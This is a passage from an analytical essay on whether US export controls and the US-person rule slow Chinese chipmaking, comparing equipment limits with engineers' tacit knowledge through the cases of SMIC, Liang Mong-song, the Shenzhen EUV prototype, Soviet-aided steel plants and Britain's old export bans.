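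Together, though, the numbers weaken the claim that scanners limit Chinese output today. At a yield of 20%, with about 90 large dies to a wafer, 1.6 million good dies take roughly 90,000 wafers, a few per cent of what AEI estimates one year's imports could process. Brown accepts that etching, deposition and other restricted tools also hold China back now, and AEI adds memory and packaging. A shortage of experienced engineers could be limiting output as well, but neither calculation would reveal that shortage, because both start from the scanners. Lithography would become the binding constraint only after China had dealt with these other constraints.

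The import figures also complicate any before-and-after test of the US-person rule. More than half of the fleet that Brown and Khan count arrived in 2024 and 2025, after the American engineers had left. Progress at Chinese fabs in those years could mean that the engineers didn't matter, or that the new machines made up for their absence.

### SMIC's 7 nm chips

The equipment view can explain how SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022 without EUV scanners, even though the United States and the Netherlands had blocked EUV partly to keep China from chips this advanced. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that SMIC relied on DUV machines stockpiled from ASML and made no breakthrough of its own. TSMC had also put its first 7 nm process into volume production without EUV, in 2018, so people who thought DUV tools were inadequate for 7 nm had misjudged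 them.

That reply saves the view, but if every new Chinese process is taken only as proof that analysts had underrated the scanners, no result could count against it. Its holders need to name limits in advance, as Brown and Khan have done for the volume of chips. For process nodes, multi-patterning implies that the penalty in cost and yield should grow as the patterns shrink. AEI cites an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, which fits that prediction. The view would be in trouble if SMIC approached TSMC's yields at 5 nm using DUV.

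Engineers can also move the limit that equipment sets. Chinese fabs have upgraded older DUV scanners to make chips that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) calls "uncomfortably close to the cutting edge". Tom's Hardware writes that such upgrades may recover meaningful capacity at advanced nodes, though never enough to equal EUV. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous chipmaking writer @lithos_graphein (2026), credits part of this progress to "a few basic fab-running principles" that most Western fabs are unwilling to follow. If that is right, know-how accounts for some of SMIC's success, but it may be codifiable know-how, closer to the discipline Intel learned from Japan than to a veteran's intuition.

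### Chinese toolmakers

Controls on equipment become less effective if China can make the equipment itself. Its toolmakers have improved, but unevenly. Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of CSET saw notable gains in certain tools but called lithography "the critical chokepoint", with Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the Chinese scanner maker, still far behind ASML and Nikon. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* quotes a supply chain executive: "Local lithography tools are still a blank spot." A rise in Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market would therefore be weak evidence by itself that China can replace foreign equipment. The share combines etchers with scanners and 90 nm lines with 7 nm ones, and a fab that buys all its etchers from Chinese makers still needs a scanner from abroad.

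The Chinese government's timetable has slipped. Its Made in China 2025 plan called for domestic production of immersion scanners before 2025 and of EUV scanners before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun to manufacture immersion machines. Starting production is a long way from supplying fabs in quantity. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history as a guide and suggests the mid-2030s for Chinese immersion scanners at commercial scale and the late 2030s for EUV. It adds that progress could be faster for reasons such as state support and the chance to follow ASML's path.

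ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers, and an EUV scanner has more than 100,000 components. A company that wants to copy a scanner has to learn how to make the components and get them to work together, and much of that knowledge is tacit. So the equipment view partly rests on the rival view that tacit knowledge sets the pace, as Khan implied in a 2019 account of China's toolmakers.

### Two fabs with the same tools

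It would count strongly against this view if two fabs had the same tools and kept getting different yields. Intel and TSMC are a partial example from before the controls. Both could buy the same immersion scanners in the late 2010s, but TSMC brought up its 7 nm process on schedule, while Intel's comparable process, which it called 10 nm, ran years late. In 2018 Intel put off volume production until 2019. It blamed low yields, partly from layers that it had to pattern four or more times. Intel had also aimed for wires 36 nm apart, against TSMC's 40 nm.

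Both sides can cite this example. Some of the best engineers in the world failed for years to make multi-patterning work, as we would expect if equipment sets the pace. Yet TSMC's engineers, with the same scanners, used their judgement to choose a pattern that the machines could print reliably.

TSMC's original 7 nm process is a much fairer benchmark for SMIC than its 5 nm and 6 nm processes, which both use EUV. If SMIC's yields on similar chips settle near what TSMC achieved with DUV, the tools explain most of the gap between SMIC and today's leaders. If they stay well below that level for years, with equally well-maintained scanners of the same generation, the cause must lie in SMIC's other tools and materials or in what its engineers know.

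## The view that barred engineers can be replaced

Even if SMIC's yields depend on what its engineers know, those engineers don't have to be American. The US-person rule selects people by citizenship, residence and location, which are weak indicators of how well someone can raise a yield. A Chinese fab that loses an American can look for an equally good engineer from Taiwan or South Korea, or the American can give up US citizenship and stay. Some people who hold this view add that the rule will push China to train more of its own engineers, leaving it with a larger supply in the long run.

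The headcounts suggest that barred engineers can be replaced. Addison estimates that 3,000 Taiwanese research engineers work in mainland China, 15 times the *Financial Times* figure of 200 US passport holders. Suppose these 3,200 people were all of China's veteran engineers and the rule removed all 200 Americans, or 6%. If the number of veterans then grew by 10% a year, it would return to its old level in about eight months. But this calculation assumes that engineers are interchangeable, and one of the 200 might be the only person at a plant who has ever ramped up production on a new process.

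Many of the Americans didn't work in fabs. Cao reviewed the published profiles of senior managers at listed Chinese companies in October 2022 and found dozens with US citizenship (*US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle*). The six companies she named design chips, make power devices or build tools, and none of them ran an advanced fab.

### Liang Mong-song

Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer with a doctorate from Berkeley, is the obvious example of a veteran from outside the United States. He spent 17 years at TSMC before moving to Samsung, where he argued for skipping the 20 nm generation and going straight from 28 nm to 14 nm. Samsung began volume production at 14 nm about half a year before TSMC had its equivalent, and won orders for Apple's A9 processor.

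TSMC sued Liang, alleging that he had passed on trade secrets. It failed to convince the courts, but Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. TSMC also argued that Liang could save Samsung a great deal of time and money without leaking anything, just by advising it which direction to take. That ability, which doesn't depend on handing over documents, is close to a definition of tacit knowledge.

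SMIC hired Liang as co-chief executive in 2017. He brought some 200 engineers with him, according to Zafar, in *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*. In December 2020 the board made Chiang Shang-yi, his former boss at TSMC, vice chairman without consulting him, and Liang wrote a letter saying he would resign. SMIC's shares fell almost 10%, according to Fortune's *Shares of China's chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020). He stayed after negotiations and gave up his board seat a year later, according to the Taipei Times (2021).

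Most of the claims about what Liang achieved at SMIC come from that letter. He wrote that in just over three years he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, work that takes an average company over a decade. By his account, 28 nm, 14 nm, 12 nm and the N+1 process were in mass production, and trial production of 7 nm would begin in April 2021. He said work had also started on eight of the hardest technologies for 5 nm and 3 nm, but full development would have to wait for EUV machines.

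Liang was defending his own record, and his count is generous. DigiTimes dates SMIC's first 28 nm production to 2015, before he arrived, and 12 nm is a refinement of 14 nm. But his main claim has held up. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) write in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips by 2022, although by 7 nm they mean N+1, which Liang counted separately.

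The yield claims are less reliable. Zafar, in *SMIC Rumored To Have Achieved 95% 14nm Chip Yield*, traces the 95% figure to unnamed industry sources and reports that other insiders doubted it because 14 nm was such a small part of SMIC's business. The figure also came without a chip size, which matters because a process that yields 95% on a 0.25 cm² chip would yield only 81% on a 1 cm² chip.

Samsung and SMIC both advanced quickly after hiring Liang, and he very likely contributed. But companies hire people like him when they are about to spend heavily, so some of the progress would probably have come anyway. The 7 nm work he favoured at SMIC also relied mostly on imported equipment and materials, according to Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020).

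Chiang is a useful contrast because he is a US citizen. The United States put SMIC on its trade blacklist three days after he joined, and he later said his citizenship "did bother me a lot", according to Asia Financial. He added that the Chinese government didn't trust him either. DigiTimes lists him among several American or British directors who had left SMIC's board by August 2022, before the US-person rule existed. SMIC lost these directors but kept Liang, and it brought out its 7 nm chips.

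Liang's case is evidence against the rule's choice of target, but it also supports the view that experienced engineers determine how fast a chipmaker advances. If one man and the team he brought could move SMIC forward by several nodes, a ban that covered them might have damaged the company. Liang was born in 1952, so SMIC will soon need people who learned from him.

### DRAM know-how from Samsung to CXMT

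In January 2024, prosecutors in Seoul indicted a former Samsung department head for giving information about Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process to CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison in February 2025. That December, prosecutors charged ten more people. They alleged that a researcher had copied out hundreds of steps of Samsung's process by hand before leaving the company, and that CXMT had then adapted the process to its own machines.

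None of this needed an American. Tacit and codified knowledge also moved together in this case. The handwritten notes were codified knowledge that anyone could have photographed. Making Samsung's steps work on different machines takes the judgement of experienced DRAM engineers, whom CXMT had been hiring from Samsung.

A criminal case can establish what someone took, but it doesn't measure how much time CXMT saved. Prosecutors also have a reason to describe the loss as large. CXMT had bought foreign equipment, so it might have reached 18 nm without the Samsung material, but later.

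### Passports and job titles

The US-person rule depends on a legal status that people can give up. Gerald Yin, who founded the toolmaker AMEC after a career at American chip companies, was the most prominent American in China's equipment industry. AMEC's earlier annual reports listed him as American, but its annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese citizen, without including a reason for the change. As a US citizen working for a Chinese company, Yin would have needed a licence to authorise the delivery of AMEC's etchers to an advanced Chinese fab, which a foreigner living in Shanghai does not need.

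Others may have acquired a second passport without giving up the first. Two people familiar with China's recruitment told Reuters that some naturalised citizens of other countries had received Chinese passports and kept their existing nationality, although China officially prohibits dual nationality. Reuters didn't say whether any of them were American. An American who did this would remain a US person and still be subject to the rule, but American officials would have more trouble finding out.

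Engineers can also keep their nationality and change jobs. The rule covers only advanced fabs, so an American engineer could move to a plant that makes nothing below 28 nm, or to a chip designer. The Chinese industry would keep the engineer but lose their skill in advanced fabs, where it matters most. Others left altogether, as happened at the memory maker YMTC.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

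China's attempt to build an EUV machine is the most ambitious known case of hiring foreign-trained engineers to get around export controls. The fullest account is a Reuters investigation, published in Daily Sabah as *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). It relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project.

According to these sources, a team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. They had taken apart and copied parts of older ASML machines. ASML's most advanced systems are about the size of a school bus, but the prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor. The team had failed to match ASML's size and made the machine many times larger to get more power. The prototype generates extreme-ultraviolet light and the team was testing it, but it had not made a working chip. The government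 wants chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

The recruits included Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML. They knew sensitive details of its technology and faced fewer professional constraints than current staff. One veteran received a signing bonus and an identification card in a false name, then found former colleagues working in the laboratory under aliases. Bonuses in the wider recruitment drive started at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Lin Nan, a former head of light-source technology at ASML, went to a state optics institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The two sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

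The project salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through chains of intermediary companies. Reuters' sources said it also used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of any such use, and Nikon declined to comment.

Above all, the team lacked precision optics like those that Zeiss, the German lens and mirror maker, supplies to ASML. Most materials absorb 13.5 nm light, so an EUV machine has to steer it with mirrors. A very good mirror reflects about 70% of the light, which leaves about 2.8% after ten reflections. With mirrors that reflect 65%, only about 1.3% remains, so each exposure takes about twice as long. The mirrors also have to be almost perfectly smooth. Gilli and colleagues write that if one were as large as Germany, its surface could deviate by only a tenth of a millimetre. An institute in Changchun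 made the prototype operational by feeding the light into its optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work.

Other writers think "operational" overstates the machine's progress. Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, calls it a "nonfunctional patchwork" of scavenged components. The disagreement is mostly about what "operational" means, since Reuters' sources meant only that the machine produces the right light, and nobody claims it has made a chip. A later Reuters report in 2026, carried by Euronext, still put the machine years from production.

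ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first chips made with the technology in 2019. If the Chinese team took as long, chips made with its machine would go on sale in 2043. The team should be faster, because it knows the technology works and has pieces of a finished machine to study. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald in *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that a one-off demonstration is possible but a system for mass production within ten years is unlikely.

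The US-person rule would have done little to stop this. The recruits Reuters described were Chinese-born engineers from a Dutch company, and Reuters named no Americans. The Dutch government is working on rules that would require universities and research institutes to screen staff, but ASML says it cannot control where its former employees work.

### Engineers trained in China

Around 100 recent graduates work alongside the project's veterans, taking apart and reassembling components of EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a part successfully gets a bonus. The graduates learn by practice, as apprentices do, and the recordings may let others copy some of what they learn.

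Graduates have also started companies. Alumni of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University founded Langdao Silex in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. In autumn 2026 it displayed, but did not switch on, a light source with a claimed output of 15 watts. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. If throughput is proportional to power, a scanner that prints 200 wafers an hour at 500 watts would print six at 15. The true figure is probably lower, because Langdao seems to measure the light where it is created, before mirrors collect it. In November 2026 another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million to develop its own light source. Its founder says the prototype is good enough for inspecting chips and testing photoresists, according to *На пути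 к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press.

These are modest results from people with no reported experience at ASML, and outsiders have not verified them. But China has many more such people to draw on. EMSNow's *China's Chips Manhattan Project And The Semiconductor Skills Race* reports about 43,000 Chinese doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, against 42,000 in the United States, and more than 50,000 against roughly 35,000 in more recent years. The two American figures probably cover different fields, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The essay's estimate that Chinese nationals earn 20–35% of the world's doctorates relevant to EUV light sources is the author's own guess.

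China was recruiting and training chip engineers before the US-person rule, so the rule did not start that effort, though it may have added urgency. Reuters found that Beijing's drive to recruit chip specialists from abroad began in 2019, and the EUV project grew out of an effort that started at about the same time. In *The US Talents Sanctions* (2022), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, five weeks after the rule, Yang Binyi and Li Mingjiang noted that Chinese universities had already been expanding their semiconductor courses significantly. Shanghai alone had set up three training campuses. Washington began pressing the Dutch to withhold EUV machines in 2018 and blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and both are likelier causes.

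### Filled posts and equal skill

Yang and Li expected the rule to hurt China and thought that the Americans who left might never return. They cited an industry forecast that China would be short of about 250,000 chip specialists in 2022. A shortage that large means China couldn't fill every post, though most of those posts had nothing to do with advanced fabs.

A fab can also lose skill even when it fills a post. Suppose engineers can study a yield fault only by running an experiment through the whole line, which takes three months. If a veteran picks the right experiment half the time, fixing the fault takes two rounds on average, or six months. A successor who is right a quarter of the time needs four rounds on average, or a year. Personnel records would show no vacancy in either case. The successor improves with practice, so the loss shrinks, but the longest delays come during the ramp,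 when the fab is already losing the most chips.

Gilli and colleagues make a broader objection in their War on the Rocks essay. They argue that the hardest part of building an EUV machine is getting the parts to work together. For example, heat from the laser and vibration from the moving mask must not disturb the other subsystems. ASML learned to manage this over decades of failures, tests and joint development with its suppliers, so the knowledge is spread among thousands of people in many organisations. A recruiter can hire only some of them. Gilli and colleagues believe these recruits can help China with particular components but cannot show it how to make the whole machine work.

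The Shenzhen prototype fits this account well. The project had people from ASML for the light source, which was working, but the optics, which ASML buys from Zeiss, were not good enough. China's immersion DUV machines have a similar gap. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, cites a *Financial Times* report that the flagship model uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. Gilli and colleagues add that Chinese makers planned to deliver only five immersion machines in 2026. They wrote after Reuters had described the prototype, so they did not predict its shortcomings.

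The objection is weaker for fabs than for toolmakers. When Liang joined SMIC, the company could buy most of its equipment from the same suppliers as TSMC, and those suppliers brought their own engineers and starting recipes. He had to make the steps of one process work together inside one company, with 200 former colleagues to help. Replacement should therefore work best for process engineers in a fab that still has its suppliers, and worst for anyone trying to rebuild those suppliers from scratch. The October 2022 controls left fewer fabs with their suppliers, because American toolmakers withdrew from the advanced fabs, though local field service engineers could still work for some other toolmakers.

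Comparing Chinese fabs would test the view better than looking at individual careers. Some fabs employed many US persons in September 2022 and others employed few. If those with many fell behind similar fabs with the same machines and access to servicing, the engineers who replaced the US persons were not as good. Fabs don't publish these figures, but the companies and perhaps some governments know them.

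### Costs to the United States

Critics of the rule also argue that it drives talent away from the United States. A Chinese-born engineer who becomes a US permanent resident counts as a US person everywhere, and can no longer take certain jobs in an advanced Chinese fab. An engineer who might want to return to China one day therefore has a reason to refuse a green card, and perhaps to build a career outside the United States.

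The reasoning is sound, but the effect may be small. Permanent residents can give up that status by filing a form, though those who have held it for many years may owe an exit tax. Engineers on temporary visas are US persons only while they are in the country. The rule probably affects naturalised citizens most, because to avoid it they would have to renounce their citizenship in person at a consulate abroad.

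Yang and Li thought the rule might also help the United States by discouraging Chinese engineers abroad from returning to China. Both effects could be real, since some engineers may avoid American residence to keep their options open while others who already have it decide not to leave. EMSNow's author argues that tighter visas and hostility to immigrants make American fabs harder to staff, an argument that would hold even if Washington repealed the US-person rule.

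Some individual choices, such as Yin's change of nationality, are documented, but an effect on recruitment to the United States remains unproven. Researchers could test for one by comparing Chinese-born chip engineers with Chinese-born engineers in fields the rule doesn't cover, to see whether the shares taking up permanent residence diverged after October 2022. The pandemic and changes in visa policy would affect both, so they would be less likely to explain a gap that opened between the groups.

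## What machines are worth without the people who know them

The three views disagree first about how much of a technology's value lies in the people who know how to use it. A researcher could measure this by comparing similar factories that all received the same new machines, only some of which also had expert teachers. The end of the alliance between China and the Soviet Union accidentally produced something close to this comparison. When Moscow recalled its nuclear scientists in 1960, it also withdrew the engineers who were teaching Chinese plants to make steel, and those plants kept yearly records.

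### The Soviet-aided steel plants

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build a set of large industrial clusters, known as the 156 Projects although the final number was 139. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows the 304 steel plants in these clusters over four decades. Each was meant to duplicate a particular Soviet plant and was due to receive Soviet machinery, blueprints and experts, who would spend about three years training its engineers, supervisors and technicians. All 304 started up with old Chinese equipment while they waited.

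Deliveries ran late for reasons mostly unrelated to the plants. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment on the Soviet side, and interpreters took longer than planned to learn Chinese. When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped its shipments in July 1960, 98 plants had received both the machines and the training, 91 had received only the machines, and 115 had received neither.

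Three Chinese plants were meant to copy the same blast furnace works in Volgograd, but only Baotou received both a furnace and training from Soviet experts. The Soviet Union shipped the furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan in 1957. Soon afterwards a fire destroyed the one meant for Taiyuan, and the alliance collapsed before anyone replaced it. The experts reached China in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but had to go home before they got to Tangshan. Clark, a specialist on both countries' steel industries who visited in the early 1960s, found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, with the same furnace, he saw workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking" and an enormous amount of scrap. Intel's factories also copied without thinking, in a sense, but engineers from the original site checked the copy.

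The comparison is fair only if luck sorted the plants. Giorcelli and Li found that the three groups had similar output, productivity and staffing in the year before their transfers were due, and that their output had followed the same trend for five years. Nor did the government favour one group with more inputs or loans afterwards. They then estimated, in simplified form:

ln(output) = plant effect + year effect + β(τ) × machines + γ(τ) × training + error

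Here τ is the number of years since the transfer. β(τ) is the lead of plants with Soviet machines over plants with neither machines nor training, and γ(τ) is the additional lead of plants that also had the training. They ran the same equation for productivity, meaning the output that a plant's workers, capital and materials do not account for.

| Comparison | Output (tons of steel) | Productivity |
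|---|---|---|
| Machines only, against neither | No clear lead for two years; 12.0% after seven years; no significant lead after 20 | 7.0% after six years; no significant lead after 20 |
| Machines and training, against machines only | 7.9% after two years; 19.1% after 20; 48.7% after 40 | 7.6% after two years; 46.4% after 40 |

The machines had some value even without the teachers. Workers at the untrained plants got more out of them after a couple of years, presumably by trial and error, and the advantage lasted until the equipment aged. But the effect of the training kept growing long after the last expert had left. Firm-level data from the other industries are consistent with this. In 1985, the value added of firms that had received both machines and training was 41.5% higher than that of firms that had received only machines, though these data start 25 years after the split and can't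 show how the gap opened.

The trained plants kept improving because they could replace the Soviet technology as it aged. They were more likely to adopt the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon. Between 10 and 20 years after the transfer, they were also more likely to install continuous casting, which had made the Soviet equipment obsolete. The untrained plants were no more likely to adopt either technology than plants that had received nothing. Some trained plants also set up schools for technicians. After China opened to trade in 1978, the trained plants imported 17.2% less Western equipment to replace their existing equipment and 20.4% more to complement it.

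This is the best available evidence that imported machines lose much of their value without people to explain them, but it is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge in particular. The experts taught mathematics, physics, chemistry and preventive maintenance, as well as a sampling routine that cut the time needed to analyse hot metal from 50 minutes to two. A good manual could have conveyed some of this, and Giorcelli and Li do not separate what the experts could have written down from what they could only demonstrate.

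The study also has no plants that received experts but kept their old machines, so it can't measure what the training was worth by itself. Its data come from annual reports in a command economy, where managers had reasons to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li think industry peers checked these reports fairly well, and that after the Sino-Soviet split officials would have wanted to play down Soviet help, which would make the measured effects too small. In 1957, fewer than 35% of engineering and technical staff in Chinese factories had any education beyond technical middle school, so a foreign expert probably adds less to a fab full of engineers with doctorates than one did then.

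For the US-person rule, though, timing matters more than any of these limits. The 1960 recall hurt the plants that the experts had not yet reached. Plants that had completed the training also lost their experts, but they later performed best. Giorcelli and Li count as trained nine plants where the experts left one to four months short of the planned 36 months. By October 2022 SMIC had operated for two decades with engineers from Taiwan, the United States and elsewhere, so for the processes it already ran, it looks much more like Baotou than Tangshan.

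Tangshan is the closer comparison for a process that nobody in China had ever run. The analogy is still imperfect, because the steel plants that received training worked out later technologies without foreign help. But they took 10 to 20 years to work out one of them, and chipmakers bring out a new node every two or three years.

### Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines

The Soviet case involves one abrupt withdrawal, whereas Britain tried for more than a century to keep both its skilled workers and its machines from leaving. The results bear on which is easier to hold back. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists the statutes. Parliament banned the export of stocking frames in the 1690s and added textile machinery and metalworking tools in several acts between 1774 and 1786. From 1718 it also acted against the recruitment of skilled workers for jobs abroad. According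 to The Gazette, the government's official journal, a court could require an artisan who had prepared to leave for such work to give security that he would stay, and could jail him until he gave it. The machinery acts also covered parts, models and plans, according to another notice in The Gazette.

People left Britain despite the ban, and some lied to customs officers about their trade. Samuel Mearbeck, a cutlery maker, wrote to his mother from Boston in 1817 that American customs men had asked how he could have left England with his tools without taking a false oath. He answered with a line from the poet Samuel Butler, roughly that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it. France kept recruiting British workers throughout the eighteenth century, according to *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the rivalry between the two countries.

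The best-known emigrant is Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill and sailed for New York in 1789. A Rhode Island firm had bought spinning frames built on the English pattern but could not get them to work. Slater built new ones, largely from memory, and had them running by the end of 1790. The firm's original frames may have been bad copies, so the story doesn't prove that good machines would have failed without him, but it fits a wider pattern. Jeremy writes in *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry* that the spread of cotton technology among Britain, France and the United States between 1790 and 1830 was "heavily dependent upon migrant artisans". He thought the greatest barrier was the secretiveness of the people who had the technology, which did not come from any act of Parliament.

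Britain lifted its ban on artisans emigrating before its ban on exporting machinery. In May 1824 a House of Commons committee reported that many able artisans had gone abroad despite the laws. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, it thought that stopping a determined artisan from leaving was "extremely difficult, if not impossible", under the existing law or any new one. The committee recommended repealing the ban on emigration completely but put off a decision on machinery. Parliament repealed the emigration ban that year.

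Parliament could have considered skilled workers more valuable than machines and still have repealed the ban on their emigration first, because it had other reasons to do so. The committee objected that the law was unjust, since it stopped workers from taking their labour to the best market while the rich could take their capital wherever they liked. Some artisans already abroad were also afraid to come home because they thought they had committed a crime.

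The ban on machinery lasted another 19 years. When William Gladstone, then the minister for trade, asked the Commons to repeal it in August 1843, he described how it failed, according to Hansard. Exporters sent machines out in parts. A part seized by customs officers was worthless without the rest, so the owner often bought it back for a nominal sum and shipped it again. The list of banned machines was out of date and omitted new and valuable ones. Exporters with a licence for a certain quantity shipped it in instalments, and officers could not easily tell whether the parts belonged to the licensed machines. In the Lords, Lord Dalhousie cited a witness who said that by such methods he could export Edinburgh Castle. The government had already licensed most of the items on the list, according to Hansard.

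Gladstone also estimated what the ban cost foreign manufacturers. Their own machine makers charged 20 to 30% more than British ones. Legally imported British machines would cost about 10% extra for carriage and 10 to 15% for duty, so manufacturers would save only 5 to 10% on a machine. Machinery made up no more than about 5% of the value of the goods, so the finished cloth would cost only 0.25 to 0.5% less. Before foreigners made machines themselves, they had relied on smuggled ones at about 50% above the British price, which by the same reckoning had added about 2.5% to the cost of their cloth.

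Gladstone was arguing for repeal, so he had reason to make the ban look futile, and he ignored any difference in quality. Lord Stanhope, who opposed him, pointed out a contradiction. If the ban stopped nothing, repeal could not greatly increase exports, yet the government was promising machine makers a great increase. Stanhope thought the state could enforce the ban by making manufacturers report whom they had sold to, which is roughly how modern export controls work. Gladstone's figures on Belgium support both sides. Belgian machinery exports had averaged £146,000 a year over the previous five years, compared with £69,000 in 1834. The ban had raised foreigners' costs a little and given Belgian machine makers customers who would otherwise have bought from Lancashire.

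War may have had a similar effect earlier. According to *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, the parts of the French Empire that were best protected from British trade by the fighting under Napoleon expanded mechanised cotton spinning more than the others. Both British bans were in force throughout, but they evidently did not keep the technology from French spinners who were sheltered from British competition.

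The two bans also undermined each other. Once artisans could leave freely, they could build abroad the machines that Britain banned from export. Dalhousie made this point in 1843, and Gladstone said foreign machine makers could do nothing without British artisans. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a non-historian's blog summary of Jeremy's article, the know-how had meanwhile shifted from individual craftsmen to small teams and then into machine tools, and policy did not keep up.

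Britain in 1800 was much weaker at enforcing its laws than the United States was in 2022. According to the same blog post, a smuggler could buy insurance against discovery at a major port, while foreign firms today go to great lengths to stay within American rules. The US-person rule is also easier to enforce. It allows an American engineer to live in Shanghai and restricts only certain work there, and most Americans have savings, relatives or a future career at home that they would put at risk by breaking it. A failure on the British scale is therefore unlikely. The British experience is more useful as a warning about substitution, because it shows how quickly knowledge spreads by another route when a law closes the most obvious one.

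### Learning rates in chip fabs

Steel and cotton production are very different from lithography. The economic studies of chipmaking are closer to the subject, but they measure how fast fabs learn and from whom, and none of them covers an abrupt loss of experts.

Irwin and Klenow's 1994 study of memory chips, which put the average learning rate at 20%, found that firms learned as much from the output of foreign rivals as from that of domestic ones, and that Japanese firms learned no faster than the rest. It also found that experience with one generation of chips was in most cases of little help with the next. Firms don't publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from quarterly prices and market shares, assuming that each firm chose its output while taking its rivals' output as given. If firms sometimes sold below cost to win market share, as American companies accused Japanese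 ones of doing in the 1980s, the inferred costs are too low for those years.

They estimate that a firm learns three times as much from a unit of its own output as from a unit of a rival's. Rivals' output still matters a great deal because there is so much more of it. Take a firm with a tenth of world output. For every 10 chips it has made, its rivals have made 90, which count for 30 at a third of the value. Its effective experience is 40, and three-quarters of that comes from other firms. If the firm began a new generation of chips with no access to what its rivals learn, its experience at the same point would be 10, which is a quarter as much, or two doublings fewer. At a learning rate of 20%, its unit cost would be 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as high, so a chip that would have cost $100 would cost $156.

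A ban on one nationality stops only a small part of this flow. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers who move between firms carry a fifth of what a firm learns from its rivals, or 6 of the 30 units. Nobody has measured the true share. By the earlier headcounts, Americans were about 200 of 3,200 foreign-trained veterans in China, or one in 16. If they carried a sixteenth of the 6 units, a ban on Americans would reduce the firm's experience from 40 to 39.6 and raise its unit cost by about 0.3%. Even if engineers carried all 30 units, the increase would be only about 1.6%.

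These figures capture only the experience that engineers bring from other firms, but engineers also improve a fab by solving problems there. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that yield improvements in chip fabs depended heavily on the engineering labour put into solving problems, not just on production volume. A fab that makes more wafers produces more data about what is going wrong, but somebody has to act on the data. The paper also found that introducing a new process slowed learning on existing ones, because it drew away scarce engineers.

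On this account, losing engineers lowers the learning rate itself. At a learning rate of 20%, a fab whose 1,000th wafer costs $10,000 gets the cost down to $4,096 by the 16,000th. If losing key staff cut the rate to 15%, that wafer would cost $5,220, or 27% more. The 15% is an assumption too, and it would take a severe loss to lower the rate that far. The gap between 0.3% and 27% depends almost entirely on what one assumes the departing engineers did. Others can take over if the engineers mainly brought news from other firms, but if they ran the fab's own problem-solving, the cost of losing them grows with every doubling of output until someone as good replaces them.

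Hatch and Mowery's result also suggests that a fab short of engineers will probably protect its newest process and move people off the older ones. The first sign of trouble may therefore be yield that stops improving at 28 nm while it continues to rise at 7 nm.

Hatch and Dyer (2004), in *Human Capital and Learning as a Source of Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, found that chipmakers with high turnover did significantly worse than their rivals, and that careful selection and training of employees sped up learning. Both findings support the view that a fab's experienced engineers determine how fast it learns. But they also found that hiring people with previous industry experience slowed learning, which is evidence against the idea that a fab can replace its veterans by recruiting a competitor's. A newcomer has to learn how the new fab's steps affect one another, and may have to unlearn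 the old fab's methods.

A fab may lose staff and hire outsiders because its yields are already poor, in which case the turnover is partly a symptom. The experienced recruits in a study of turnover and yields are also mostly hired one at a time, whereas Liang Mong-song brought a whole team to SMIC. Recruiting a team may work better than recruiting individuals, but one case isn't enough to show that.

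*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász, Lane and colleagues, 2024) presents preliminary estimates suggesting that learning by doing in chips is smaller than people commonly believe, but that much of it crosses borders. Goldberg and colleagues attribute this cross-border learning to technology transfer between countries and to companies that design chips and have others make them. Such a company works closely with its manufacturer and can take what it learns to the next one. Huawei's design arm was among TSMC's largest customers until American controls ended the business in 2020, and it later became SMIC's most important customer for 7 nm chips. Goldberg and colleagues stress that firms choose whether to share knowledge abroad, and can withhold it from a whole country.

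### One channel among several

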